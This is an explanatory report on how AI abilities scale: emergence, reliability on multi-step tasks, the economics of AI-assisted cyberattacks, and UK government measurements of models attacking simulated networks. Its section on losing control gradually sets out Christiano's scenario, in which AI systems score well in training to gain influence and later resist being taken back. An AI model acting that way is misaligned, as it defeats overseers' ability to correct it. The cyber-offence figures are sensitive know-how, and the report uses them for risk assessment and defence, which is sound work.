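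Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, had found much the same on MMLU and on C-Eval, a Chinese equivalent. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them repeatedly during training. All three scored at chance until their training loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. The probability they assigned to the correct choice followed the same pattern.

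The Brier score did improve before that point, but Du and colleagues warn that a better Brier score doesn't always mean better performance. Suppose a model answering a question with four options gives 25% probability to the right one and 75% to a single wrong one. Its Brier score is 1.125, where lower is better. If it later gives 25% to every option, its score improves to 0.75, although the probability it gives the right answer hasn't changed. Schaeffer and colleagues relied on the Brier score for their LaMDA result, so the same problem could affect it, at least for questions with more than two options.

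Another explanation for the jumps is luck. Developers usually train one model of each size, so they don't see how much the results would vary between runs. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on addition using hundreds of random seeds, which set things like a network's starting weights. They trained the models on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one that had learned to handle longer numbers and one that had not, with few in between. The clusters remained under a continuous measure of error. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose fairly gradually. A curve drawn from one run at each size would jump wherever a failed run was followed by a successful one.

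On this account, the jump is real for any particular model, even though the probability of success changes smoothly. A developer who can afford only one large training run can therefore forecast only the odds of success.

Zhao and colleagues found similar clusters when they reset the last layer of a small Qwen model 80 times and retrained it on a mixture that included MMLU questions. But the runs in the failing cluster scored close to zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because they didn't produce valid multiple-choice answers. Some of the sudden improvement on MMLU may therefore come from learning how to answer multiple-choice questions, a much smaller change than learning medicine or law.

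*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case of an abrupt change inside a model. The researchers examined copies of the Pythia language models saved at many points in training, at five sizes and with ten random seeds for each. One task was to continue a sequence of numbers that had already appeared in the prompt. The probability of the correct next number stayed very low for a long time, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. Over the same interval, the model learned which earlier words or numbers to draw on, a process called attention. When the researchers transplanted the later copy's attention patterns into the earlier one, the earlier copy recovered most of the missing performance. The scoring rule can't have caused the jump. But the tasks were simple and the largest model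 had only 410 million parameters, so it is uncertain whether more complex abilities arise in the same way.

Berti and colleagues conclude in their survey that continuous metrics smooth out some of the reported jumps but not others. That seems right, but it hardly addresses whether the abilities are harmful. Schaeffer and colleagues mention dangerous capabilities in their introduction as a reason people care about emergence, but they tested arithmetic, benchmark questions and pictures. Most of the jumps that remain under continuous metrics involve exam questions and number sequences. To judge whether an ability is dangerous, one has to ask which score corresponds to damage.

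### A task with 32 steps

A hypothetical attack takes 32 steps, all of which must succeed. It has the same structure as a 32-token answer graded by exact match, so the chance of completing it is the reliability of each step raised to the 32nd power. The table also shows a partial-credit score, in which an examiner grades each step separately, and the chance of success if the attacker can retry any failed step once.

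| Reliability of each step | Average steps correct, out of 32 | Whole task succeeds | Whole task succeeds, with one retry per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 28.8 | 3.4% | 72.5% |
| 95% | 30.4 | 19.4% | 92.3% |
| 98% | 31.4 | 52.4% | 98.7% |
| 99% | 31.7 | 72.5% | 99.7% |

Between the first row and the last, the partial-credit score rises by 10%, while the chance of completing the attack without retries rises 21-fold. A thousand attempts would produce about 34 successes in the first case and 725 in the second. If each success does the same damage, the expected harm also rises 21-fold. An evaluator who looked only at partial credit would see a slight improvement in a system that was already good at the task.

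In the image experiment, the researchers chose the cut-off, and a different one would have removed the jump. Someone grading the attack can't choose how many steps it requires, because that depends on how the hospital has arranged its network. If the intruder needs all 32 steps to reach the hospital's records, giving credit for 29 of them doesn't bring the intruder any closer to the records.

### When steps are not independent

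The figures assume that every step is equally reliable, that one failure doesn't affect the next and, in the third column, that any error is fatal. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same assumptions to work out how long a task a model can complete. For a success rate *s*, the length is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of finishing one of about 693 steps. Progress that looks negligible on a test of single steps can therefore greatly increase the length of the tasks a model can finish.

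Their experiments show how real models depart from the formula. They gave each model a list of words with numbers attached, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B, the best of the models they tested on this version, was almost perfect on the first turn, but its chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. Its accuracy on each turn was declining, partly because models made more mistakes once their context contained their own earlier mistakes. Raising a model's first-step reliability to the 32nd power would therefore have overestimated its success. Larger models also showed this effect, but models that reason before they answer did not. GPT-5, the best of those in 2025, could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

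Retries, however, raise the chance of success. With one retry per step, a system that is 90% reliable does as well as one that is 99% reliable without retries. This works only if the system notices that a step has failed and can still try again. Both are possible when a program won't compile, but a failed login that alerts the security team may end the attack. An attacker can also start over, perhaps with a different target. If each attempt has a 3.4% chance of success, 20 independent attempts give about even odds of at least one success.

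With good enough error correction, the length of a task almost stops mattering. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system called MAKER that solved a million-step version of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, without an error. Without correction, a system would need an error rate below one in 1.4 million steps to have an even chance of finishing a million steps. The paper also reports that the error rate per step changed little as the researchers added disks. The puzzle is a favourable case because every move has a known right answer, which is true of few attacks.

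Retries don't help with a step that the model always gets wrong. *LEAD* (2026), a study of long reasoning tasks, found that one such step makes success practically impossible even if the model answers many times and takes a majority vote. Suppose that a model is 99% reliable on 31 steps of the attack and always fails the other. It averages 30.7 correct steps and never completes the task. If the next model is 99% reliable on that step too, the average rises to 31.7 and the success rate rises from zero to 72.5%. Learning a single step causes the jump in the success rate but barely changes the average number of correct steps.

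The earlier model could already do most of an attack, and a skilled person could have supplied the missing step. A test of what the AI can finish alone would therefore have understated the danger.

### Scores for forecasting and scores for harm

If the reliability of each step follows a steady trend, a forecaster can project it and calculate when the whole task will become feasible. Someone who expects reliability to rise from 95% to 98% can predict that success on the 32-step task should rise from 19% to 52%, as long as the assumptions hold. The jump still happens even when it is predicted, and the completed attacks still affect the people they target.

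Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, object to the mirage argument on similar grounds. They point out that a smoother metric does not explain the sudden rise in exact match, which is what they wanted to understand. Their method, PassUntil, keeps the strict metric and looks for rare successes among as many as 100,000 answers per question. Using results from smaller models, they predicted the score of a model with 2.4 billion parameters on a set of programming exercises and were off by 0.05%. Performance on some other tasks improved faster than their formula allowed. Snell and colleagues also note that in many practical and policy-relevant settings, the metric people care about may be discontinuous.

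Partial credit is therefore usually the better score for forecasting, because it shows progress while the success rate is still close to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues recommend continuous metrics for this purpose. They also acknowledge that the best metric depends on what people value, and that they knew of no research on whether human judgement has thresholds. However, small errors in forecasting the underlying quantity become larger errors in the predicted success rate. If each step is 97% reliable instead of the forecast 98%, the chance of completing all 32 steps is 38% instead of 52%.

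Counting completed tasks is often the right way to measure harm, but it depends on how the damage occurs. If someone sends a thousand fraudulent messages, the losses grow roughly in proportion to the number that work. A thief who copies a company's files at step 20 and gets caught at step 30 has still taken the files. In cases like these, harm rises gradually with the model's reliability, and a score that gives credit for partial success reflects the damage better than one that counts only complete success.

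## How can steady improvement lead to catastrophic harm?

An AI ability can improve steadily and still lead to catastrophe, because the harm also depends on what an attack costs, who can carry one out and how quickly defenders respond. The success rate on a task with many steps can rise steeply while the reliability of each step improves slowly. Even without such a jump, a slow fall in the cost of an attack can be enough to lead to catastrophe. Some researchers also argue that people could lose control of AI gradually, through a long series of changes that each look reasonable. The main counterargument is that defenders get the same tools as attackers and have time to adapt.

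### Cheaper attacks

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, start from a simple economic rule: criminals launch an attack only if they expect it to earn more than it costs. If an attempt costs *c*, succeeds with probability *s* and brings in *g*, it pays when

s × g > c

Put another way, *g* must be larger than c/s, the average cost of one success. That cost falls when computing gets cheaper or a model becomes more reliable.

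Suppose 1,000 targets are worth $500 each to a criminal and another 100,000 are worth $40 each. A successful attack costs $600 at first, and the cost halves every year.

| Years elapsed | Cost per success | Targets worth attacking | Criminals' takings if they reach them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $600 | 0 | $0 |
| 1 | $300 | 1,000 | $500,000 |
| 2 | $150 | 1,000 | $500,000 |
| 3 | $75 | 1,000 | $500,000 |
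| 4 | $37.50 | 101,000 | $4.5 million |
| 4.3 | $30 | 101,000 | $4.5 million |

The cost falls smoothly, but the number of targets worth attacking rises a hundredfold in the fourth year, after two years in which nothing seems to happen. Someone could have predicted the date by knowing what the targets were worth, but not by tracking the AI alone. The jump happens because the targets' values are clustered. If they were spread evenly between $40 and $500, the number worth attacking would rise gradually.

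There is some evidence that real attacks are moving in this direction. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) describes a prototype in which a language model runs an extortion attack, locking a victim's files and writing the ransom note. Average payouts had passed $2 million by 2025, and gangs preferred prominent victims. A complete run of the prototype cost about $0.70 at GPT-5's prices, which could make much smaller victims profitable. But the $0.70 covers only the model's computation, and a criminal also has to collect the money and avoid arrest.

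*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) concluded that the attacks it introduced were probably still too expensive to be profitable. It added that this was unlikely to last, because the price of a given level of model performance had fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold in three years. Even a 9-fold fall means the price halved about every 11 months, slightly faster than in the example.

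Defenders can raise the cost of a successful attack again. If an attempt costs $3 and succeeds 10% of the time, each success costs $30 on average. Halving the success rate raises that to $60, and the 100,000 smaller targets are no longer worth attacking. Arrests also raise the cost, and victims who refuse to pay reduce what attackers gain.

The example also falls far short of a catastrophe. At $40 a victim, criminals would need 25 million victims to take a billion dollars, the benchmark in the California and New York laws. But the damage can be much larger than the amount the criminals take. Koch (2026), in *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense*, cites a survey of small and medium-sized European firms in which 57% said that a serious cybersecurity problem would probably put them out of business. Murphy and Stone point out that many such firms have spent little on security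 because nobody bothered to attack them. The last targets to become worth attacking may therefore be the easiest to break into.

### More copies

An AI system no better than a skilled person can do far more harm than that person if someone runs thousands of copies of it. Murphy and Stone argue that a shortage of trained attackers, not vulnerable companies, has limited the number of cyberattacks. They cite research in which turning a software flaw into a working attack took about three weeks on average. At that speed, one expert could produce about 17 a year, and a thousand copies of an equally good AI system could produce about 17,000. Training a thousand experts takes years, but running a thousand copies of a model takes only enough computing power.

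*Agentic AI Security* (2025), a survey of research on AI agents, notes that people can run such attacks in parallel. It reports that even GPT-4, now an old model, could exploit publicly known flaws for a few dollars each, less than a human attacker would cost.

A larger number of attacks can also change the kind of harm they cause. When an extortion gang disables the records at one hospital, ambulances can take patients elsewhere, but not if the gang does the same to every hospital in the region on the same night.

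Running more copies of a model, like retrying more times, doesn't help with a step the model always gets wrong. Copies of one model may also find the same flaws, so a thousand of them could add much less than a thousand different experts. A company that runs the model on its own servers can look for suspicious bulk use and cut it off, but it can't do this once an attacker has the model's weights.

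### More users

The danger from an ability can keep growing after the ability has stopped improving, as more people gain access to it. Suppose one person in a million would use a certain AI system to commit mass murder if they could. If the system's capabilities stay the same while the number of people with access grows from 10,000 to 100 million, the expected number of would-be killers among them rises from 0.01 to 100.

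More people gain access to dangerous abilities as models get cheaper to run and developers release weights. For example, the prototype in *Ransomware 3.0* could run on a single ordinary server with a modest open-weight model. How far open-weight models lag behind the best models affects how long a dangerous ability remains available to only a few people.

People can benefit from an ability without understanding it. Koch expects small criminals to buy services that generate fraudulent messages, adapt published attacks and advise on what to do after breaking in, but he doesn't expect all of them to become advanced hackers. He discusses Copy Fail, a flaw in the core of the Linux operating system that became public in 2026. It let someone with a limited account on a machine take full control of it. Finding a flaw like that takes unusual skill, but once somebody publishes a way to exploit it,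 much less skilled attackers can use it.

This mechanism matters most when a would-be attacker lacks only AI. If a weapon also requires rare materials or a well-equipped laboratory, wider access to a model creates fewer capable attackers. Developers can slow the spread by restricting access, but once they publish a model's weights, nobody can recall every copy.

### Slow defences

Steady exponential growth can overtake a defence that grows by a fixed amount each year, even if everyone can predict the growth. Imagine that attackers find 50 flaws a month in a company's software, and that the number doubles every six months. The company can fix 400 a month, and each year it hires enough people to fix another 100 a month. After 18 months, attackers find 400 flaws a month and the company can still fix them all, with capacity for 550. Six months later, they find 800 and it can fix 600. After three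 years, they find 3,200 and it can fix 700.

Many organisations are slower than this imaginary company. Murphy and Stone quote British government figures showing that only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40% used two-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity in addition to a password. Businesses tend to spend more on security only after a successful attack. This can be rational for them, because much of the cost of a breach falls on the customers whose data is stolen.

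Whether Andrew Ng is right that people will have plenty of time to stop a harmful ability therefore depends on who has to act. A forecast helps a company that can change its systems in a week, but it does little for a hospital that depends on a fifteen-year-old program whose supplier has gone out of business, or for a legislature that needs three years to pass a law. Automatic updates would help, as would making companies pay for the damage their negligence causes to others.

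### Rare disasters

Losses are heavy-tailed when a few extreme events account for most of the total. If 999 attacks cost $10,000 each and one more costs $1 billion, that one attack causes 99% of the damage. An analyst could study hundreds of the smaller attacks, correctly find that AI was making them only slightly worse, and miss nearly all the risk.

A small improvement in reliability can make a catastrophe much more likely. If 100 groups each attempt a devastating attack and each has a 0.01% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1%. If each group's chance rises to 0.1%, that figure is almost 10%, and at 1% it is 63%. An AI system that raised each group's chance to 1% would still fail 99 times out of 100, so it would look quite unreliable in a test.

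Defenders usually learn from successful attacks, but they may not get the chance after a severe enough disaster. A single attack can be this destructive only if the damage spreads, for example through software that a whole industry uses or through a contagious disease. Koch recommends separating computer networks from one another and rehearsing recovery from backups. Such measures limit the damage from each successful attack, which is useful even if nobody can reduce the number of attempts.

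### Losing control gradually

In the cases so far, people use AI to attack other people. *What failure looks like* (2019), by Paul Christiano, describes a different kind of failure. Christiano researches AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He expected people to hand over more and more decisions to AI systems that pursue slightly wrong goals. He thought catastrophe would probably not begin with a malicious system taking its makers by surprise.

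Machine learning works by trial and error, so it is best at goals that people can measure quickly. A police department can measure reported crime, for example, but it can't directly measure how safe people are. An AI system that searches for ways to lower reported crime will find some that prevent crime and others that discourage victims from reporting it. At first, officials notice the problem and choose a better measure. As the systems become too complicated for people to understand, officials need AI to find the faults, and they have to train that AI on measurable goals too. In this way, companies and governments might drift further from what people want while people grow richer. Christiano thought there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong.

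He also described a more violent ending. Training keeps whatever behaviour scores well, and a system that wanted influence for its own purposes would have good reason to score well, since doing so would earn it more responsibility. Such systems might behave usefully for years. Then a war or a serious cyberattack could cause many of them to fail together, when society depended on them too heavily to recover. In this story the systems' abilities and responsibilities grow gradually, but the collapse is sudden. Christiano added that if people were good at correcting small failures, they might never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to act.

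In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Christiano said that people would eventually be unable to take back the work they had delegated to AI. Once they had delegated it to something like 100 billion AI "employees", he argued, nearly everyone doing anything in the world would be an AI that did not want them to take it back.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, offer a version that doesn't need any AI to seek power. Their argument has these steps:

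1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't function without human work.
2. As AI becomes cheaper and better than people at most tasks, competition pushes companies and governments to replace them.
3. Institutions that no longer need people have less reason to serve them, and people have less power to insist.
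4. Losing influence in one area makes it harder to defend influence in others.
5. The result could be a permanent loss of human control, and possibly extinction.

Kulveit and colleagues support the claim about governments with the example of countries that rely on oil revenue. These governments depend less on their citizens' taxes and can use oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal. Kulveit and colleagues think a state funded by taxes on AI companies might be in a similar position. It could also use machines to replace soldiers and police officers, who can currently refuse orders.

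Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy, having the state tax AI profits and distribute the money, would make people depend on the state for their income just when the state had stopped depending on them. It would protect people only as long as the government remained on their side.

### Objections to the gradual scenarios

The economist Robin Hanson objected to Christiano's scenario in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*. He pointed out that economists' extensive research on agents whose interests differ from their employers' had not found smarter agents to be more of a problem, other things being equal. For example, a twelve-year-old monarch who needs someone to run the kingdom isn't obviously worse off choosing a cleverer minister.

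Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson put this to Christiano for *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI* (2020). He answered that his scenario needs only ordinary rents. AI systems would save what they gained, and the loss would come later, when they had more influence over the future than people did. Suppose that people's share of the world's wealth shrinks by 1% a year, while total wealth grows by 5%. After 69 years, people would be more than 14 times as rich but own only half of everything. Economic research on agents measures the size of these rents but has little bearing on what AI systems would do with them. Hanson responded that he had never claimed the research ruled the scenario out, only that people who think AI is so different from other agents should have to show why.

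Davidson raised other doubts in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He argued that if AI takes all the jobs, the income goes to the humans who own the companies and machines, and they could have AI systems invest for them. The leaders of a few governments and companies would also have truthful AI advisers, if alignment had succeeded, and strong reason to stop before losing power themselves. He guessed that a future in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI was a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

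Kulveit replied in the comments that property rights exist only because a state enforces them, and that formal authority can become empty. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the name of the king, who has practically no say in how the government spends it. Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose their powers quietly. Charles I was executed, and Parliament drove out James II. This history suggests that people losing power tend to notice and fight, although it also shows that they can lose.

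Davidson's point about ownership seems right for people who own a lot, but it offers little comfort to those who live on wages. Davidson also accepts that the process could concentrate power among very few people. For most people, that outcome might be hard to distinguish from the one Kulveit and colleagues describe.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios more broadly for portraying every feedback loop as making matters worse and society as sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. Historically, people have organised against technologies and changed how others used them. He expects conflict over AI to redirect or even reverse its spread, and thinks that the mere expectation of very advanced AI could cause major disruption. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance, but they expect competition to defeat it, since a country that refuses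 to automate would fall behind its rivals. Measuring an AI model cannot settle this disagreement, because the outcome depends on whether people act while employers still need workers and governments still need soldiers, and on whether rival countries can agree to hold back.

### When defenders win

Growth in AI abilities also helps defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, worked out who gains when both sides of a conflict put in more effort. In their simplest example, a program has *N* flaws. An attacker finds *A* of them at random and a defender finds *D*, and the attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. As long as neither number is larger than *N*, the attacker can expect to have

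A × (N − D) / N

usable flaws. If there are 100 flaws and the two sides always find equal numbers, the results are:

| Flaws that each side finds | Flaws that only the attacker knows |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 25 | 19 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 75 | 19 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

Better tools for finding flaws help the attacker at first, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Once each side can find more than half of the flaws, further improvement helps the defender, because the defender misses so few. Steady progress can therefore make things worse for some years and then better.

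This happens only if the defender keeps up. If the defender stays at 25 flaws while the attacker goes from 25 to 100, the attacker's usable flaws rise from 19 to 75. Murphy and Stone think many companies are in this position. Large technology firms are not. Google, for example, used AI to find a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, and the flaw was fixed before the affected version came out.

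The formula also assumes that nobody adds new flaws, but programmers add them constantly, so defenders have to find flaws faster than programmers create them. On the other hand, AI tools may lead attackers and defenders to the same flaws, which would help defenders because they can fix the flaws they find.

In some conflicts the defender never catches up. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider a ship that fires one interceptor at each incoming missile. If interceptors work 90% of the time and every missile that gets past them hits, ten missiles produce one hit and a thousand produce a hundred. Doubling both sides' weapons always doubles the hits, because the defender can't build a solid wall of interceptors around the ship. Garfinkel and Dafoe left deceptive emails and attacks with pathogens for later research, so the result for software flaws may not apply to them.

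History is somewhat encouraging for defenders. In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (2023), Tabarrok argued that new technology seldom shifts the balance for long, citing the lack of a long-run trend in deaths from conflict. Cullen O'Keefe replied in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* (2024) that such deaths don't measure how easy it is to attack, though he agreed that the lack of a trend suggests some kind of stability. Deaths could be low because attacking is hard, or because it is so easy that everyone is afraid to start a war.

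Steady progress is most likely to favour defenders when the number of weaknesses is limited, repairs quickly reach everyone who needs them, and society can survive the attacks that succeed in the meantime. Attackers have the advantage when they adopt new tools sooner than defenders do, new weaknesses appear faster than anyone can repair them, or a single successful attack does irreversible damage.

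## Was the growth of AI cyber offence foreseen, and has it done harm?

British government forecasters correctly expected AI to help people break into computer systems, mainly by making familiar kinds of attack quicker and cheaper. Neither they nor the researchers who test AI expected it to improve at hacking as fast as it did. Officials have so far described harm that is real but far from catastrophic. Britain is a useful test case because one public body has published dated forecasts and another has tested successive models on the same tasks.

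### What the forecasters expected

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, advises Britain on defending its computers. In January 2024, its report *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* forecast that AI would almost certainly increase the number of cyberattacks and make them more damaging over the next two years. The NCSC expected attackers to use AI to improve their existing methods. It thought more advanced uses were unlikely before 2025 and that only groups with good data, expertise and money would manage them. In NCSC assessments, phrases such as "unlikely" and "almost certainly" each stand for a set range of probabilities.

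The assessors also rated how much AI would help different attackers, on a scale that runs from minimal uplift through moderate uplift and uplift to significant uplift. Some of their ratings were:

| Task | Highly capable states | Other capable states, firms that sell to states, organised crime | Less-skilled criminals and activists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving people and obtaining passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift |
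| Writing malicious software | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift |
| Moving through a network after breaking in | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |

They expected beginners, who started from a low base, to gain the most, and to do so in the least technical part of the work. They assumed there would be no major breakthrough in transformative AI (AI that changes society profoundly) and advised readers to keep that assumption under review.

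The next forecast was the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025. The NCSC now expected the most significant development to be AI that helps people find and exploit software flaws. Attackers already needed only days to start using a newly published flaw, and the NCSC thought AI would almost certainly shorten that time. It judged fully automated advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027", because skilled people would still have to take part. It also wrote that "technical surprise is likely", meaning it expected some developments it could not predict.

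In 2026 the NCSC extended its projections to 2028, in *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026) and in an annual review published on 3 November. The agency thinks that by 2028 attackers will highly likely have used AI-powered malicious software to extort money from an operator of critical national infrastructure, and that China, Russia and other states will be using AI routinely in their cyber operations (Constantin, *NCSC annual review*, 2026). It still thinks attackers are more likely to use AI to scale up existing methods than to find new flaws (ABC News, *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure*, 2026).

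Most of these forecasts give a probability for the direction of change but no figure for its size. The 2024 forecast that attacks would almost certainly increase would have come true whether attacks rose by 5% or fivefold. Such a forecast is hard to get wrong and of limited use to a company deciding how many security engineers to hire.

### How researchers measure the trend

For figures on the pace of change, the best source is the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. AISI, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, estimates a time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given success rate. The method has four steps:

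1. Researchers assign each cyber task the time that a human expert would need for it. They timed people on more than a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.
2. A model attempts the tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens on each.
3. From its success rates on tasks of different lengths, the researchers estimate the length at which it would succeed 80% of the time.
4. They fit an exponential curve to the results of the best models at each date.

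If the horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, had a horizon of 16 minutes. This means it would succeed at about 80% of tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes, if they resemble the tasks in the test. The horizon does not measure how long the model itself works.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models. Then Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did substantially better than either trend implied. AISI did not know whether they marked a new, faster trend or a single departure from the old one.

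The 4.7-month figure doesn't depend much on any one of the earlier models. Leaving out each in turn gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The larger problem is that the test has become too easy. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. The newest models complete nearly all of these, so the researchers can't tell at what task length the models would begin to fail. The token limit holds scores down, and without it the success rates are too high for the researchers to calculate a horizon. The tasks also cover only some of the skills that a real attack needs.

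Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, applied a similar method to 291 tasks with the help of ten security professionals. It reported a horizon of 30 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and about three hours for the best models of early 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus used a 50% success rate, an easier standard than 80%, so its horizons are not comparable with AISI's. The doubling times are easier to compare:

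| Estimate | Period | Doubling time | Growth in two years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus, cyber tasks | Since 2019 | 9.8 months | 5-fold |
| AISI, cyber tasks | Estimate of November 2025 | 8 months | 8-fold |
| Lyptus, cyber tasks | Since 2024 | 5.7 months | 19-fold |
| AISI, cyber tasks | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 34-fold |
| AISI, from software results by the non-profit METR | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 52-fold |

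The recent estimates all show that progress has sped up and that the doubling time is now around five months. The doubling times in the last three rows differ by at most six weeks, but because growth is exponential, they imply anything from 19-fold to 52-fold growth over two years.

The token limit matters just as much. When Lyptus raised GPT-5.3 Codex's limit from two million tokens to ten million, the model's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, that increase equals about ten months of progress. The Lyptus researchers took it as a sign that they were still underestimating the rate of progress.

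### From 16 minutes to eight hours

Someone who trusted the AISI trend could have used it to estimate when a model would reach an eight-hour horizon, roughly a working day. Eight hours is 480 minutes, so the horizon has to grow 30-fold from 16 minutes. The time needed is

T = d × log₂(480 / 16) ≈ 4.9 × d

| Horizon to reach | Doublings needed | Time at 8 months per doubling | Time at 4.7 months per doubling |
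|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.9 | 15 months | 9 months |
| 4 hours | 3.9 | 31 months | 18 months |
| 8 hours | 4.9 | 39 months | 23 months |

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. If growth is counted from that release, a model with an eight-hour horizon would arrive around the end of 2028 at the slower rate and in August 2027 at the faster one. Three months of new data therefore made the projected date 16 months earlier.

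The second date was probably also far too late. Mythos Preview, from April 2026, completed the six longest tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once the researchers removed the token limit. Six tasks are too few to establish an exact horizon, but the results are consistent with a horizon of at least eight hours, reached in about seven months instead of 23.

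The comparison makes the trend look slightly less accurate than it was, because Sonnet 4.5 was not the best model at cyber tasks when it came out. If the best model had a horizon of 32 minutes, one doubling was already complete, and the rest would have taken 18 months at the faster rate, which is still more than twice as long as it took.

AISI describes its curve as an imperfect model of past results, not as a prediction, and says the evidence can't show when AI will reach any particular threshold. So the institute did not make a failed forecast, but a government that had planned around the curve would have been about a year late.

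### Longer attacks and larger budgets

Most of these tasks test a single skill. A real attack usually takes many steps in a row, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps, and another, Cooling Tower, imitates an industrial control system and takes seven.

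*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on these two ranges. Each new generation did better than the last. With 10 million tokens, the oldest model, GPT-4o, completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones, and the newest, Claude Opus 4.6, completed an average of 9.8.

Models also got further when the researchers let them spend more computing power during the attack. The improvement was log-linear, which means that multiplying the tokens by ten adds roughly the same number of steps each time:

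steps ≈ a + b × log₁₀(tokens)

Here *a* and *b* are constants for a given model. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, which would raise an average of 10 steps to about 16. The researchers found no point at which the gains stopped, though the gains must stop at 32 steps. The person running the model needs no extra skill to get this improvement, only a little more money. A run of 100 million tokens with Opus 4.6 cost about $85.

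The best single run in that study reached 22 steps. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range. A later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, although the best models in February had averaged fewer than two of Cooling Tower's seven steps. As in the hypothetical 32-step attack discussed earlier, the average number of steps rose for a long time before any model completed an attack.

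These ranges are easier than real networks because the model starts with access to the network and nobody is defending it. The estimates of how long experts would take are also rough. AISI has put The Last Ones at 14 hours of expert work in one publication and about 20 in another.

### How long before anyone can download it

The delay before open-weight models catch up with the best models gives defenders time to prepare. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the delay at 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. Lyptus estimated it at 5.7 months.

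The lag of 4 to 7 months comes from two kinds of test. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, matched models from February 2026 on single-skill tasks, but on the cyber range The Last Ones it got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. Open models may therefore be further behind at sustaining a long attack, though AISI considers the cyber ranges weaker evidence because it has few of them. Open models are also cheaper. A 100-million-token run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model, which completed fewer steps.

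If the same delay applied to Mythos Preview, people could have downloaded an equivalent between August and November 2026. AISI warns against this inference because its results can't show whether open models will reproduce the unusually large advances of that April.

### Zero Energy

After Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, AISI built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. AISI built it with SpecterOps, a security firm, and the NCSC reviewed the design. In earlier ranges the builders had planted a route for the model to find. Here they planted none and used stronger security controls. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, gives the outcome for three OpenAI models, and Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, adds the times and costs:

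| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Cost of the median run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra from having a twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

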